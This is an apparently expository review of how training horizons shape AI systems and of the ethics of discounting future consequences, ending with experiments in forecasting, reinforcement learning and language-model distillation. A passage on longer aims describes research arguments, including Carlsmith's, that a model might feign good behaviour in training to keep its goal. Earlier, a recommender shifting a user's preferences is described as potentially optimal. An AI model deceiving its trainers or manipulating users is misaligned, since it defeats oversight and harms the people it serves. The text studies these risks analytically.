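| Data from | Lesson 1 | Lesson 2 | Lesson 3 | Choices of the next version |
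|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 10 | drill, drill, theory |
| Version 1 | 4, 3 | 3, 10 | 2, 10 | drill, theory, theory |
| Version 2 | 4, 10 | 3, 10 | 2, 10 | theory, theory, theory |

Theory looks like a bad choice in lesson 1 at first, because the data come from a program that would switch to drill in lesson 2. Each retraining corrects the choice one lesson earlier. Version 3 gives up the 4 solved problems to get the 10, even though each version only compares two numbers.

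A predictor trained on data from a system's current policy estimates the final result of taking an action now and then continuing with that policy. Choosing the action with the highest estimate in every situation gives a new policy that is at least as good. Data from the new policy then update the estimates, which may reveal further improvements. When no change of action would improve the estimates, the policy is optimal. Researchers call this procedure policy iteration, and it provably converges when the estimates are exact and the task is finite with fixed rules.

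Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary retraining of a greedy recommender has the same structure. Their short proof assumes sufficiently small prediction errors. They also warn that accurate long-term predictions are hard to obtain, that users and content change over time, and that real recommenders filter and reorder their results. They say nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect, so the convergence of actual products remains a conjecture.

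They believed that nobody had published the argument explicitly, but earlier work came close. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) noted that repeatedly serving recommendations and retraining, with some exploration, would keep improving the policy. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) made a similar point about repeated updates, but its researchers made only one update.

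Repeated retraining can produce a system that plans ahead, but only over the period its metrics cover. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the longest such period as the system's real horizon. A tutoring assistant repeatedly retrained on end-of-session ratings could learn to arrange the whole session to earn a good rating, but it would not plan beyond the session. If the metric were an algebra exam taken two years later, each round of retraining would have to wait for the results.

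Developers can avoid waiting for long-term results by estimating them. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training on short episodes, with a bonus at the end of each based on the user's expected later behaviour, such as the number of sessions per month. If the estimate is accurate, the objective accounts for behaviour well beyond the end of the episode.

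### How the horizon affects influence on users

A system can have lasting effects on people even if its objective covers only one step. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. Clickbait is the best choice for a recommender that counts only the next click, but it can be a poor one over a longer horizon.

Longer horizons can also make harmful influence worthwhile. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once his views have changed, he rates each further step at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. They prove a more general version for simple problems with no chance events, in which a user's preferences can change once and never change back. If the average reward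 after the change is higher than the best average without it, changing the user's preferences is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon.

Lengthening the horizon can either create or remove an incentive to influence the user. In one artificial case, leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Extending the horizon from 5 to 10 steps would therefore introduce the problem, and extending it from 10 to 20 would remove it.

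### Could short training produce longer aims?

Some researchers argue that a model could come to pursue results that come later than any its training rewarded. Their arguments are conjectures, although some of what they describe is easy to observe.

Imitation is one way a system can come to look far ahead. A language model trained to predict the next piece of text learns to continue the letters of founders, generals and parents who planned decades ahead. Each prediction is a short task, but if someone asks the model to act as such a person, its answers may follow a long plan. Models can clearly imitate far-sighted people, but it is much less certain whether a long-term aim would persist without the request or survive later training that rewards something else.

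Selection between models might also favour longer-term behaviour. Suppose a company trains a hundred copies of a model on daily rewards and, every fifty days, replaces the worst half with copies of the best half. The daily updates don't reward work that brings results a week later, but the fifty-day selection does. Carroll and colleagues cite a related argument by Krueger and co-authors that the training set-up can accidentally reveal to a system with a one-step objective the value of influencing people. Engineers who try many settings and keep the most successful model also select in this way, though much more weakly. However, selection favours whatever habits worked well over fifty days, and these need not include a general aim of doing well in the long run.

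A third argument is that if training tends to find simple goals, it may find one with no end date, because a goal without a deadline is simpler. For example, "collect as many stamps as possible" is shorter than "collect as many stamps as possible before midnight". But nobody has shown that the length of an English phrase reflects how easily a neural network learns the corresponding goal.

The most worrying case involves deception. If a model's goal differs from what its developers reward, and it cares only about the present episode, it pursues that goal openly and scores badly. If it also cares about the future, it may behave as the developers want so that training does not change its goal. This behaviour scores better, so training could favour caring about the future. But training could also correct the goal directly, and it's unclear which change it would reach more easily.

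Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. It defines an episode as the period whose results can affect a given training update. If episodes last a month, training penalises a model for ignoring consequences that arrive within the month. But no update can depend on the state of distant galaxies trillions of years from now, so a model that gave up reward within the month for the sake of those galaxies would score worse, just as it would with five-minute episodes. A model with long-term aims would avoid this penalty if it earned high reward now because it expected that to serve those aims later.

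Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop aims that extend beyond the episode. A model trained on longer episodes gets more practice reasoning about later consequences and probably predicts them better, and such aims could use those abilities. He also has a "very hazy" intuition, which he says he doesn't know how to justify, that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely. Simplicity doesn't clearly support this intuition, since he sees no strong reason to think that "five minutes" is a simpler limit than "a month".

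Developers may also try to create long-term aims deliberately. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit cannot wait a year for the result of every training episode. It can instead have people judge, after a short episode, whether the model's actions are likely to raise profits. Carlsmith notes that the model might learn to pursue profit or only to satisfy the judges. The training method MONA similarly rewards individual steps according to an overseer's view of their future value.

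When a system is retrained on a long-term metric, real outcomes eventually correct the predictor, but here nothing corrects the judges unless the company waits for the results. They may be able to tell that a strategy will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also seriously harm others. In that case they give equal rewards to a model that would avoid the harm and one that wouldn't, and the company cannot tell which it has trained.

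## Whether distant consequences should count for less

Engineers discount later rewards mainly for practical reasons, such as reducing noise in training. Whether a consequence deserves less weight because it comes later is a separate question. Economists and philosophers have argued about it for roughly a century, mostly over public projects that impose costs on people now and benefit people not yet born.

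A government might count a benefit a century from now for less than the same benefit today because the recipients will probably be richer, because something may stop the benefit from ever arriving, or because nobody can tell whether the project will produce it. Pure time preference instead gives less weight to well-being solely because it comes later, even when it is certain and goes to people who are no better off.

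### The Ramsey rule

In *Discounting for Public Policy*, Greaves (2017) sets out the framework that most economists use. A benevolent planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, multiplies each date's total by a weight, and adds the results. Well-being depends on consumption, which includes purchases and things like clean air. The social discount factor, R(t), is the most consumption the planner would have people give up today to gain one extra unit t years from now.

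Suppose the weight on well-being shrinks at a constant rate δ, the rate of pure time preference. Suppose also that consumption per person grows at rate g, and that each 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra unit by η per cent. After t years an extra unit adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much well-being as it does today, so

R(t) = e^(−δt) · e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t),

and the discount rate on consumption is

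r = δ + ηg.

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey. The number η measures how much less an extra pound matters to a richer person. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change. Its rate of about 1.4% a year was much lower than the rates in traditional climate models, as *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) notes. The Review set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at about 1.3%. The economist William Nordhaus used roughly 1.5%, 2 and 2% for the same three, which give a rate of 5.5%. The table shows the steps from one position to the other, changing one number at a time.

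| Assumptions | Rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern: δ = 0.1%, η = 1, g = 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| δ raised to 1.5% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| η also raised to 2 | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| g also raised to 2% (Nordhaus) | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two discount rates. Someone who rejected it completely but kept Nordhaus's other numbers would still discount at 4% and value the damage at about $20,000.

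Critics sometimes blurred the difference between δ and r. Mankiw (2006), in *Nordhaus on the Stern Review*, reproduces a passage in which Nordhaus called the Review's social discount rate "essentially zero", which is true of δ but not of r. Quiggin (2006), in *reviewing the stern review again*, complained that a newspaper article had made the same mistake.

Disagreements about δ and η are mostly about values, since they concern how much a later or richer person's gain should count. People disagree about g because it has to be predicted, which climate change makes harder. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Ramsey discounting calls for subtracting climate damages from economic growth rates*, point out that economists often use growth in output to estimate growth in consumption, although climate damage makes the two diverge. If consumption grew by 1% a year instead of 2%, Nordhaus's other numbers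 would give a discount rate of 3.5%, and the million dollars of damage would be worth $32,000 today. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, the rate would be −0.5%, and the damage would count for more than a million dollars today, because it would affect people poorer than we are.

The rule also treats everyone alive at the same date as equally rich. Greaves warns that this simplification is far from harmless, since the people who would pay to limit climate change are mostly affluent and many of the beneficiaries live in poorer countries. Suppose a payer consumes $40,000 a year, and consumption in the beneficiary's country grows from $2,000 a head to about $7,300 over a century. With η at 1, an extra dollar is worth more than five times as much to the later person as to the payer, so by the growth argument the later benefit should get extra weight in this case.

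### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible and came from a failure of imagination. Before him, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick had argued that, from an impartial point of view, the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Both appeal to the idea that when suffering happens, like where it happens, does not make it better or worse.

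Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen illustrated the objection to discounting by asking readers to imagine dying of cancer at twenty-one because Cleopatra had wanted a second dessert. At a discount rate of even 1% a year, compounded, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh more than 400 million deaths two thousand years later.

Parfit's main contribution was to separate pure time preference from the reasons people give for it. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he considers harms such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation. He thought that planners who worry that a remote forecast may be wrong should discount it according to how improbable it is. Some remote forecasts, such as how long nuclear waste stays dangerous, are quite reliable, and a constant yearly discount would shrink them just as much as guesses about equally distant events. He also thought that if later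 people will be richer, planners should give less weight to their extra income, but that a richer person's death is no less bad.

This reasoning applies to the Stern Review's own 0.1% figure, which Stern justified as an allowance for the chance that humanity will not survive. The figure is therefore a discount for risk, although it is used as δ in the formula. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* similarly defends positive rates as a response to outcomes that the economic model leaves out. Neither view implies that people who do exist later matter less.

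### Replies to it

Impartiality may be the wrong standard. Most people think parents may favour their own children, and perhaps a generation may favour its children over remote descendants. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers agree on a δ of zero partly because they have neglected such agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. If concern halved with each thirty-year generation, it would fall by about 2.3% a year, more than Nordhaus's δ.

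Parfit objected that special ties may permit people to spend more on their own children but don't seem to permit them to inflict grave harm on strangers. He also objected that the discount should stop growing at some point, because we owe something even to strangers with whom we have no ties. If the weight halves every thirty years, a person living three centuries from now counts for about a thousandth as much as someone alive today. The argument from special obligations therefore seems better suited to decisions about savings than to decisions about nuclear waste, and even for savings it doesn't obviously support a constant rate.

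A low δ may also demand too much of people alive today. The Cato Institute's *nordhaus vs stern* quotes Nordhaus's example of a "wrinkle" in the climate that destroys 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. By his calculation, the Stern Review's assumptions would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption now, about $7 trillion, to remove it. With η at 1, losing a given percentage of consumption counts the same however rich people become, so only the δ of 0.1% a year reduces the weight of later losses. At that rate, losses that continue forever count as much as a thousand years of undiscounted losses. A thousand years at 0.01% is 10% of a year's consumption, and the two-century delay reduces it to about 8%. This simplified calculation assumes a constant population and gives a lower figure than Nordhaus's, but it shows how a tiny annual loss can justify such a large payment.

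The economist Partha Dasgupta made a related objection about saving. Take a simple economy where investment earns a constant return ρ. The best plan is then to save the fraction

s = (1 − δ/ρ)/η

of income. With a 4% return and Stern's values, s is 97.5%, which is far more than any society saves. With η at 3 and δ still at 0.1%, it falls to 32.5%. So one can avoid the extreme conclusion by giving more weight to poorer people, who in a growing economy are the earlier ones, without saying that earlier people matter more as such. Parfit thought there was a more direct answer: if morality limits how much anyone must sacrifice, planners should state that limit, because a discount rate would also reduce harms that cost little to prevent.

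The remaining reply is mathematical. Undiscounted totals of well-being over an endless future are usually infinite, as in an endless training task, so they can't be used to rank the options. One can try to rank the infinite lists of each generation's well-being directly. Suppose odd-numbered generations have well-being 0 and even-numbered generations have 1, and a policy raises the first generation to 1. The policy looks like an improvement because it helps someone and harms nobody. But the lists with and without the policy both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so rearranging the generations turns one list into the other. If no possible rearrangement of the generations is allowed to affect the ranking, the two lists must rank equally.

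Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that the problem remains under a much weaker form of impartiality, which only allows swaps between two generations at a time. No ranking of all infinite lists of generations' well-being can satisfy this condition, favour every improvement that harms nobody, and be continuous, meaning roughly that tiny changes to everyone's well-being never overturn a clear preference. Tjalling Koopmans had already shown in 1960 that a set of plausible conditions on such rankings implies some preference for earlier well-being, even though none of the conditions is explicitly about impatience.

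These results show that keeping impartiality means giving up something else, but there are several options. Complete rankings of infinite futures exist if we give up continuity, although later work showed that nobody can write one down explicitly. We can also accept that some infinite futures are not comparable. And a constant yearly chance of extinction makes the expected total finite, as long as well-being at each date is bounded. It is hard to see why a difficulty in ranking infinite futures should make a death in 2126 less important than a death now.

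### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's very low discount rate but argued that economists are much less sure about which rate to use than they think. He had shown in 1998 that this uncertainty favours low rates for the distant future.

Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% and will never change. A planner should average the discount factors, because these determine what a later dollar is worth today. Over one year, the factors are 0.990 and 0.935, and their average of 0.962 corresponds to a single rate of 3.9%. Over a century, the factors are 0.370 and 0.001, and their average of 0.185 corresponds to a rate of only 1.7%.

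| Years ahead | Average discount factor | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0.321 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.068 | 1.4% |

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a million dollars of damage in 100 years has an expected present value of about $185,000, compared with $20,000 at the average rate of 4%. Nearly all of the $185,000 comes from the 1% case, because at 7% the damage is worth almost nothing today.

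The result depends on the rate persisting from year to year. If it jumped between 1% and 7% independently each year, the equivalent rate would stay at 3.9% at every horizon. Christian Gollier also pointed out that the calculation can be run forward, from present to future value. A dollar invested today grows to $2.70 in a century at 1% and to about $868 at 7%. The average of these amounts corresponds to an annual rate of 6.3%, so an investor who compares projects by their final value seems to need a rate that rises with the horizon. Gollier and Weitzman later agreed that the conflict disappears once the calculation includes how much people would value the money in each case, and that the long-run rate then declines towards the lowest possible one.

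Weitzman's argument concerns uncertainty about the discount rate, so a planner with no pure time preference could accept it. The resulting curve is similar to hyperbolic discounting, but the planner may have good reason to revise a decision later, after learning more about the true rate.

Experts may be closer on the final rate than the Stern–Nordhaus dispute suggests. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues surveyed philosophers and economists, and both groups favoured a long-run rate of about 2%. At that rate, a million dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $138,000 today. Experts can agree on r and still disagree about its parts. If η is 1, for example, 2% growth with no time preference gives the same rate as 1% growth with a δ of 1%.

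### When nobody can foresee the effects

All of this assumes that the planner has some idea of what an action will do. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, examines the worry that we mostly don't. Greaves thinks that even the effects of helping an old lady across the road don't fade with time. The delay this causes changes when many people meet and so, before long, which children they conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do is then among the effects.

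The later effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their sum will typically be around 80 units from zero. This distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

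Unforeseeable consequences need not prevent a reasonable choice. Helping an old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so might walking past her, and no evidence makes either outcome more likely. If we give the two equal probabilities, they cancel out when we compare expected values, and we can choose based on the foreseeable benefit. The philosopher James Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when the evidence favours neither side. The principle can give contradictory answers. For example, someone who knows only that a book has a single-coloured cover could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or a much smaller one (red, blue, green and so on). Greaves replies that such cases show only that the principle needs restrictions. Medical statistics relies on similar reasoning, and the two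 stories about the dictator are exactly symmetrical.

She is more concerned about complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons to expect large long-run effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Evaluators count the children's lives saved, but saving children also affects future population size, and there are reasonable arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong.

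Suppose saving a life is worth 30 units directly and its effects on population are worth either 50 or −50. Donating has positive expected value only if the probability of the bad case is below 80%. If the evidence supports any probability from 40% to 90%, it doesn't settle whether donating has positive expected value. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person should then hold the whole range of probabilities instead of choosing one. Whether donating is allowed then depends on the decision rule. A permissive rule forbids an option only if some alternative has higher expected value at every probability in the range, so it allows both donating and refraining. A strict rule forbids an option if an alternative has higher expected value at any probability in the range, so it allows neither.

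Greaves admits that a simpler reply may be right, which is that we should settle on the best single probability we can and act on it. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying Cluelessness*, tries to show, without relying on ranges of probabilities, that the problem is real. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would put even the case of the old lady in doubt.

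The bednet case raises an empirical question, how child survival affects birth rates, and a partly ethical one, whether a larger population is good. Better data could reduce the uncertainty about the first. Neither answer depends on how much people who live later matter.

### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Greaves's argument leaves open how quickly foresight declines as we look further ahead. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how slowly it must decline for the far future to dominate a decision. Longtermism is the view that in most important choices, what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. The model compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health programmes, which produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is research to reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently ends or ruins human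 civilisation.

Tarsney deliberately chooses assumptions that make the second option look weak. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise the chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. The $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Any later benefit lasts until an event makes the original success irrelevant. Civilisation might collapse later anyway, or, if it had collapsed during the thousand years, another might have replaced it. If such events occur at rate r per year, the benefit lasts at least t years with probability e^(−rt). The rate r measures how quickly influence fades and is separate from the Ramsey discount rate.

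Suppose humanity stays on Earth and enjoys six billion healthy years of life per calendar year. The expected benefit is then

p × 6 billion ÷ r = 0.00012/r.

The research would need about 83 million years of undisturbed benefit to match the 10,000 healthy years from public health, so r must be below about 0.000000012. If humanity instead spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time, and r only has to be below about 0.000135. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of that of the health programmes.

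| Disrupting events per year (r) | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The Stern Review assumes a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, which corresponds to the first row. If that risk continued beyond the next thousand years, the health programmes would win easily in both versions. A pure time preference of 0.1% would have the same effect in the formula, although it would express a value judgement rather than a forecast.

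The research does much better on less pessimistic numbers. If the $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion and the solar system came to support a hundred times today's well-being, the research would come out ahead at any r below 0.006, even if civilisation stayed Earthbound. Tarsney's main reply to the sceptic, however, is that nobody knows r. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that we settle the stars and, given that, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is 0.000001 or lower, the 47 million in the table is multiplied by one in a million, which still leaves the research worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. As in Weitzman's argument, the slowest rate of decay ends up dominating the average.

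This rescue relies on very small probabilities. On pessimistic assumptions, the advantage of the research may depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people doubt that anyone should give up a nearly certain benefit for such a small chance, however large the prize. Tarsney shares some of this unease, but notes that more optimistic estimates raise the probability to about one in a hundred million. Readers can also reject his inputs. One reviewer put the chance of some of the most favourable scenarios as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

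His model also assumes precise probabilities and leaves out harmful side effects of the research, so it does not resolve Greaves's complex cases, where even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Estimating r is a forecasting problem, but existing forecasting studies cover years or decades and provide little evidence about its value. Better forecasts would also not settle whether to stake $1 million on a chance of 10⁻¹⁸, because that dispute is about how to choose under risk.

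## Experiments that vary the training horizon

Developers have to choose how far ahead consequences count in training, however much weight later ones deserve. Researchers have varied this horizon in forecasting models, simulated robots and language models.

### Forecasting step by step or all at once

A model can forecast a value at a distant date in two ways. In iterated forecasting, it predicts the next step, treats that prediction as an observation, predicts the step after it, and so on until it reaches the date. In direct forecasting, it predicts the distant value from the last real observation in one calculation.

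Suppose a lake keeps 95% of a pollutant from one month to the next, but a model has estimated 97% from noisy measurements. Its forecast for next month is only about 2% too high. Iterated over 20 months, the model predicts that 54% of the pollutant will remain. The true figure is 36%, so the forecast is 52% too high. A direct model would estimate the 20-month figure from pairs of measurements 20 months apart, so monthly errors would not compound. But 100 months of records contain only five separate stretches of that length, so the direct estimate could be badly wrong.

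Krupakar and Kandappan (2025) describe the same trade-off in *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis*. Iterated forecasts vary less from one training sample to another, but their errors accumulate, so forecasters tend to avoid them at long range. When Krupakar and Kandappan tested a range of neural networks on readings from an electricity transformer, the error rose steadily with the forecast horizon for all but two of the networks.

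A compromise is to have the model predict one step at a time, feeding each prediction into the next, and to train it by comparing the whole run of predictions with what happened. The length of the run is the training horizon. It is the forecasting version of the objective horizon, because errors beyond it don't affect what the model learns.

### The best training horizon

Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, studied how long that run should be. In their set-up, training reduces the average squared error over K steps,

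L = (1/K) · Σ (x(k) − f^k(x(0)))², for k from 1 to K,

where x(k) is the true state after k steps and f^k(x(0)) is the forecast after the model has applied its own rule f to the starting state k times. Training also averages this over many starting states.

A model trained on long runs also forecasts well at short range, because it can't be right after 20 steps if it went wrong in the first few. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model can be nearly right for one step and still drift over many. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues compare how much accuracy a model trained on short runs loses at long range with how much a model trained on long runs loses at short range. In their analysis, the ratio of the first loss to the second grows exponentially with the gap between the two horizons if the system is chaotic, and in proportion to the gap if the system repeats a cycle.

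Training on longer forecasts is also harder. The chaotic rule from earlier doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. Suppose a model knows the form of this rule but has to learn the multiplier, whose true value is 2. From a start of 0.3, raising the multiplier from 2.000 to 2.001 moves the five-step forecast only from 0.600 to 0.612. The error changes smoothly, so training can reduce it gradually until it reaches the right multiplier. Over the same range, the 20-step forecast sweeps through the whole interval from 0 to 1 roughly 400 times, so the error rises and falls hundreds of times. Training that reduces the error a little at each update will stop at the nearest low point, even if the multiplier there is wrong.

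Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues prove that the number of such rises and falls grows exponentially with the training horizon in chaotic systems and linearly in cyclic ones. The proof applies only to models that are already fairly close to correct, so it does not cover the start of training.

Their experiments show the two effects together. They trained neural networks on four simulated systems, including a double pendulum and a food web, and varied the training horizon. In each case the error first fell as the horizon grew and then rose again. The best training horizon was longer than one step, but it rarely matched the horizon at which they tested the forecast. They found similar results with a detailed weather simulation, sea surface temperatures and Amazon's share price, although the share price results varied a lot.

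The best horizon also depended on computing power. In the food web, longer training favoured a longer horizon, presumably because the model had more time to work through a rough loss landscape. Choosing a horizon can therefore take a lot of computation, since the one that works best in quick trials may be too short for the final run. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues also tried starting with a short horizon and extending it gradually. This beat one-step training. It also beat the best fixed horizon for the simple cycle, but not in more chaotic systems, where it did worse.

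When a model has the right equations and error-free data, training it over a long horizon has no benefit. One-step training leads to the same correct parameter values, with fewer local minima where it could get stuck. Longer training is useful because models are imperfect, and a small flaw may be visible only after many steps.

The theory assumes that each observation reveals the system's whole state, that this state fully determines the next one, and that the training data cover every condition the system enters. A pendulum comes close to meeting these assumptions, but a school system doesn't, and if its pupils have started to use chatbots, it may be in a condition that no earlier data cover. The share price data also violated the assumptions, but one company's record is weak evidence about other changing systems.

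### When distant errors mislead

After each run of predictions, training calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change to each adjustable value would change the error, and moves the values in the direction that reduces the error. Every forecast step contributes to the gradient. A distant step's contribution passes through many repeated applications of the model, and each application can magnify it. This magnifies the unpredictable part of the error as much as the part the model could have avoided, so a large contribution from a distant step may be mostly noise.

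Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Distant Gradients Need Not Be Reliable*, measured the reliability of distant gradients in an artificial system with known noise. The system consists of eight numbers, each of which keeps between 90% and 99.5% of its size at every step and then receives a random addition. For the most persistent numbers, 79% of the variation 24 steps ahead can be predicted from the present, compared with 0.6% for the least persistent. More distant steps contributed more to the gradient, but a smaller proportion of their contribution was useful signal. Beyond 24 steps, each further step added more noise than signal.

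Nobody can separate signal from noise so exactly in real data, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether following each step's contribution would reduce the error on unseen data. One of their datasets contained brain recordings from 16 people watching a film. In that dataset, the typical contribution would have increased the error for 45 of the 64 forecast steps.

This figure does not show that distant consequences are unlearnable in general. Each step lasted 20 milliseconds, so all 64 cover only 1.3 seconds, and the count includes near steps as well as distant ones. The model also failed to forecast these signals, with a relative error of 1.89, worse than the 1 it would have scored by forecasting zero at every step. Misleading updates are unsurprising when a model has found so little to predict. In a global weather dataset and one set of transformer readings, by contrast, the contributions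 grew with distance but mostly remained useful.

Zhao and colleagues propose keeping the long run of predictions while giving less weight to unreliable contributions. In the simplest case, the weight is

P/(P + R),

where P is the average squared size of the predictable part and R that of the noise. Gabaix and Laibson's patient decision-maker weights a noisy signal about the future by the same formula. Distance has no effect of its own here, so a distant contribution keeps nearly all its weight if it is reliable.

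The method reduced forecast error by 5% to 14% on four datasets in which the recent past was informative and outside influences were weak. It made little difference on two others and increased the error by about 7% to 8% on another two. With only three training runs per dataset, just one of the four improvements was clearly distinguishable from chance. It occurred in a simulated system, where the relative error fell from 1.05 to 1.00, no better than always forecasting zero. A harder problem is that P and R cannot be worked out from the gradients alone, so the method needs an assumption about the noise. If that assumption is wrong, the method can suppress a signal that the model should have learned.

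### Discount factors close to 1

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count in training, with an effective horizon of 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, using values of γ from 0.9 to 1, and scored every version on its total undiscounted reward. Performance improved as γ rose to about 0.99 and then declined, although in theory it should have kept improving as γ approached 1, where the training objective matches the score.

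The paper attributes the poor results with γ below 0.99 to short-sightedness and those with γ above it to unstable learning. A small grid world in the same paper illustrates the short-sightedness. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, but only half a point per step while standing in a puddle along the way. The best route gives a total of −6.5. An agent with γ below about 0.7 stays in the puddle and ends with −11, because the end of the losses is too far away to affect its choice.

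Tessler and Mannor had a second model learn a substitute reward, rather than trying to make training with a high γ more stable. With discounting, the substitute ranks whole attempts in the same order as the real reward does without it. They prove that such a substitute exists for every γ above 0 when tasks have a fixed length. It improved the hopping robot's performance at all the settings where short-sightedness was the problem, including 0.99, but did not fix the instability above that.

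In 2022, Li and colleagues looked more closely at the instability, using tasks that reward long-range planning. In one, a simulated robot has to visit 15 zones as fast as possible within 2,000 steps, and the zones are in new places each time. In another, each zone has its own deadline, so the robot may need to take an inefficient route to reach a zone before it expires. They trained the robot with PPO, a standard algorithm, and scored it without discounting. It did worse when trained with γ = 1 than with γ = 0.99, even though γ = 1 matches the undiscounted scoring.

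Without discounting, reward totals are noisier, so PPO can easily misestimate how much reward will follow from each situation. Li and colleagues changed the algorithm to estimate the spread of the total as well as its average, which made updates more cautious where the spread was large. At γ = 1, the modified algorithm matched or beat ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99 on all their tasks and was clearly better on the one with deadlines, although it generally needed more training.

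On the deadline task, a robot that used a hand-designed division of the task into smaller goals collected more total reward than the robot trained with a discount factor of 0.99, but scored lower when the rewards were discounted at 0.99. Simple failure to learn therefore doesn't explain why the robot trained at 0.99 did worse on total reward, the measure that mattered, since it did better on the measure used in training.

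Both experiments are several years old and used small networks in simulated worlds. Performance did fall near γ = 1, but in the second experiment a modest change to the algorithm removed most of the drop. The drop is therefore better evidence about the algorithms of the time than about whether a system can learn from late rewards.

### How far feedback reaches within an answer

A similar problem has since appeared in language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GR-OPD*, studied a form of training in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. The student writes an answer to a mathematics problem, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, in it. The feedback on token t is

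r(t) = log q(t) − log p(t),

where q is the teacher's probability for that token and p is the student's. It is positive if the teacher considers the token more likely than the student did.

The simplest method credits each token only with its own feedback. But an early token also affects everything that follows, such as when it commits the student to the wrong approach. Wang and colleagues therefore credit every token with a score for the whole answer:

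S = Σ γ^(t−1) · r(t) / Σ γ^(t−1).

Here γ discounts feedback by its distance from the start of the answer. Dividing by the total weight prevents an answer from scoring higher just because it is longer.

They compared γ = 1 and γ = 0.99 in three teacher-student pairs of Qwen3 models. With γ = 1, performance declined as the answers grew longer, after an initial rise in two of the pairs. With γ = 0.99, performance kept improving, and length grew more slowly or stayed fairly stable. They measured performance by automatically checking whether the final answer was correct. This check was not part of the training objective, so the student could score better on the teacher-based objective while getting worse at mathematics.

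Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's feedback becomes unreliable when a long answer no longer resembles text the teacher would produce. Repetitive passages may then get better feedback than the answer's average so far, so adding more of them raises the score. They checked part of this explanation in one pairing, where scores at γ = 1 became more closely tied to length and less to correctness. Discounting limits the damage by giving late feedback very little weight.

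Lowering γ was not enough to make training stable. When the researchers trained directly on the discounted score, all five pairings failed in a similar way. They also had to compare each answer with others to the same question and remove most or all of the score that the whole group shared. With both changes, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with the simplest method in every pairing (45.1% against 34.1% in one of them). But that comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the longer horizon.

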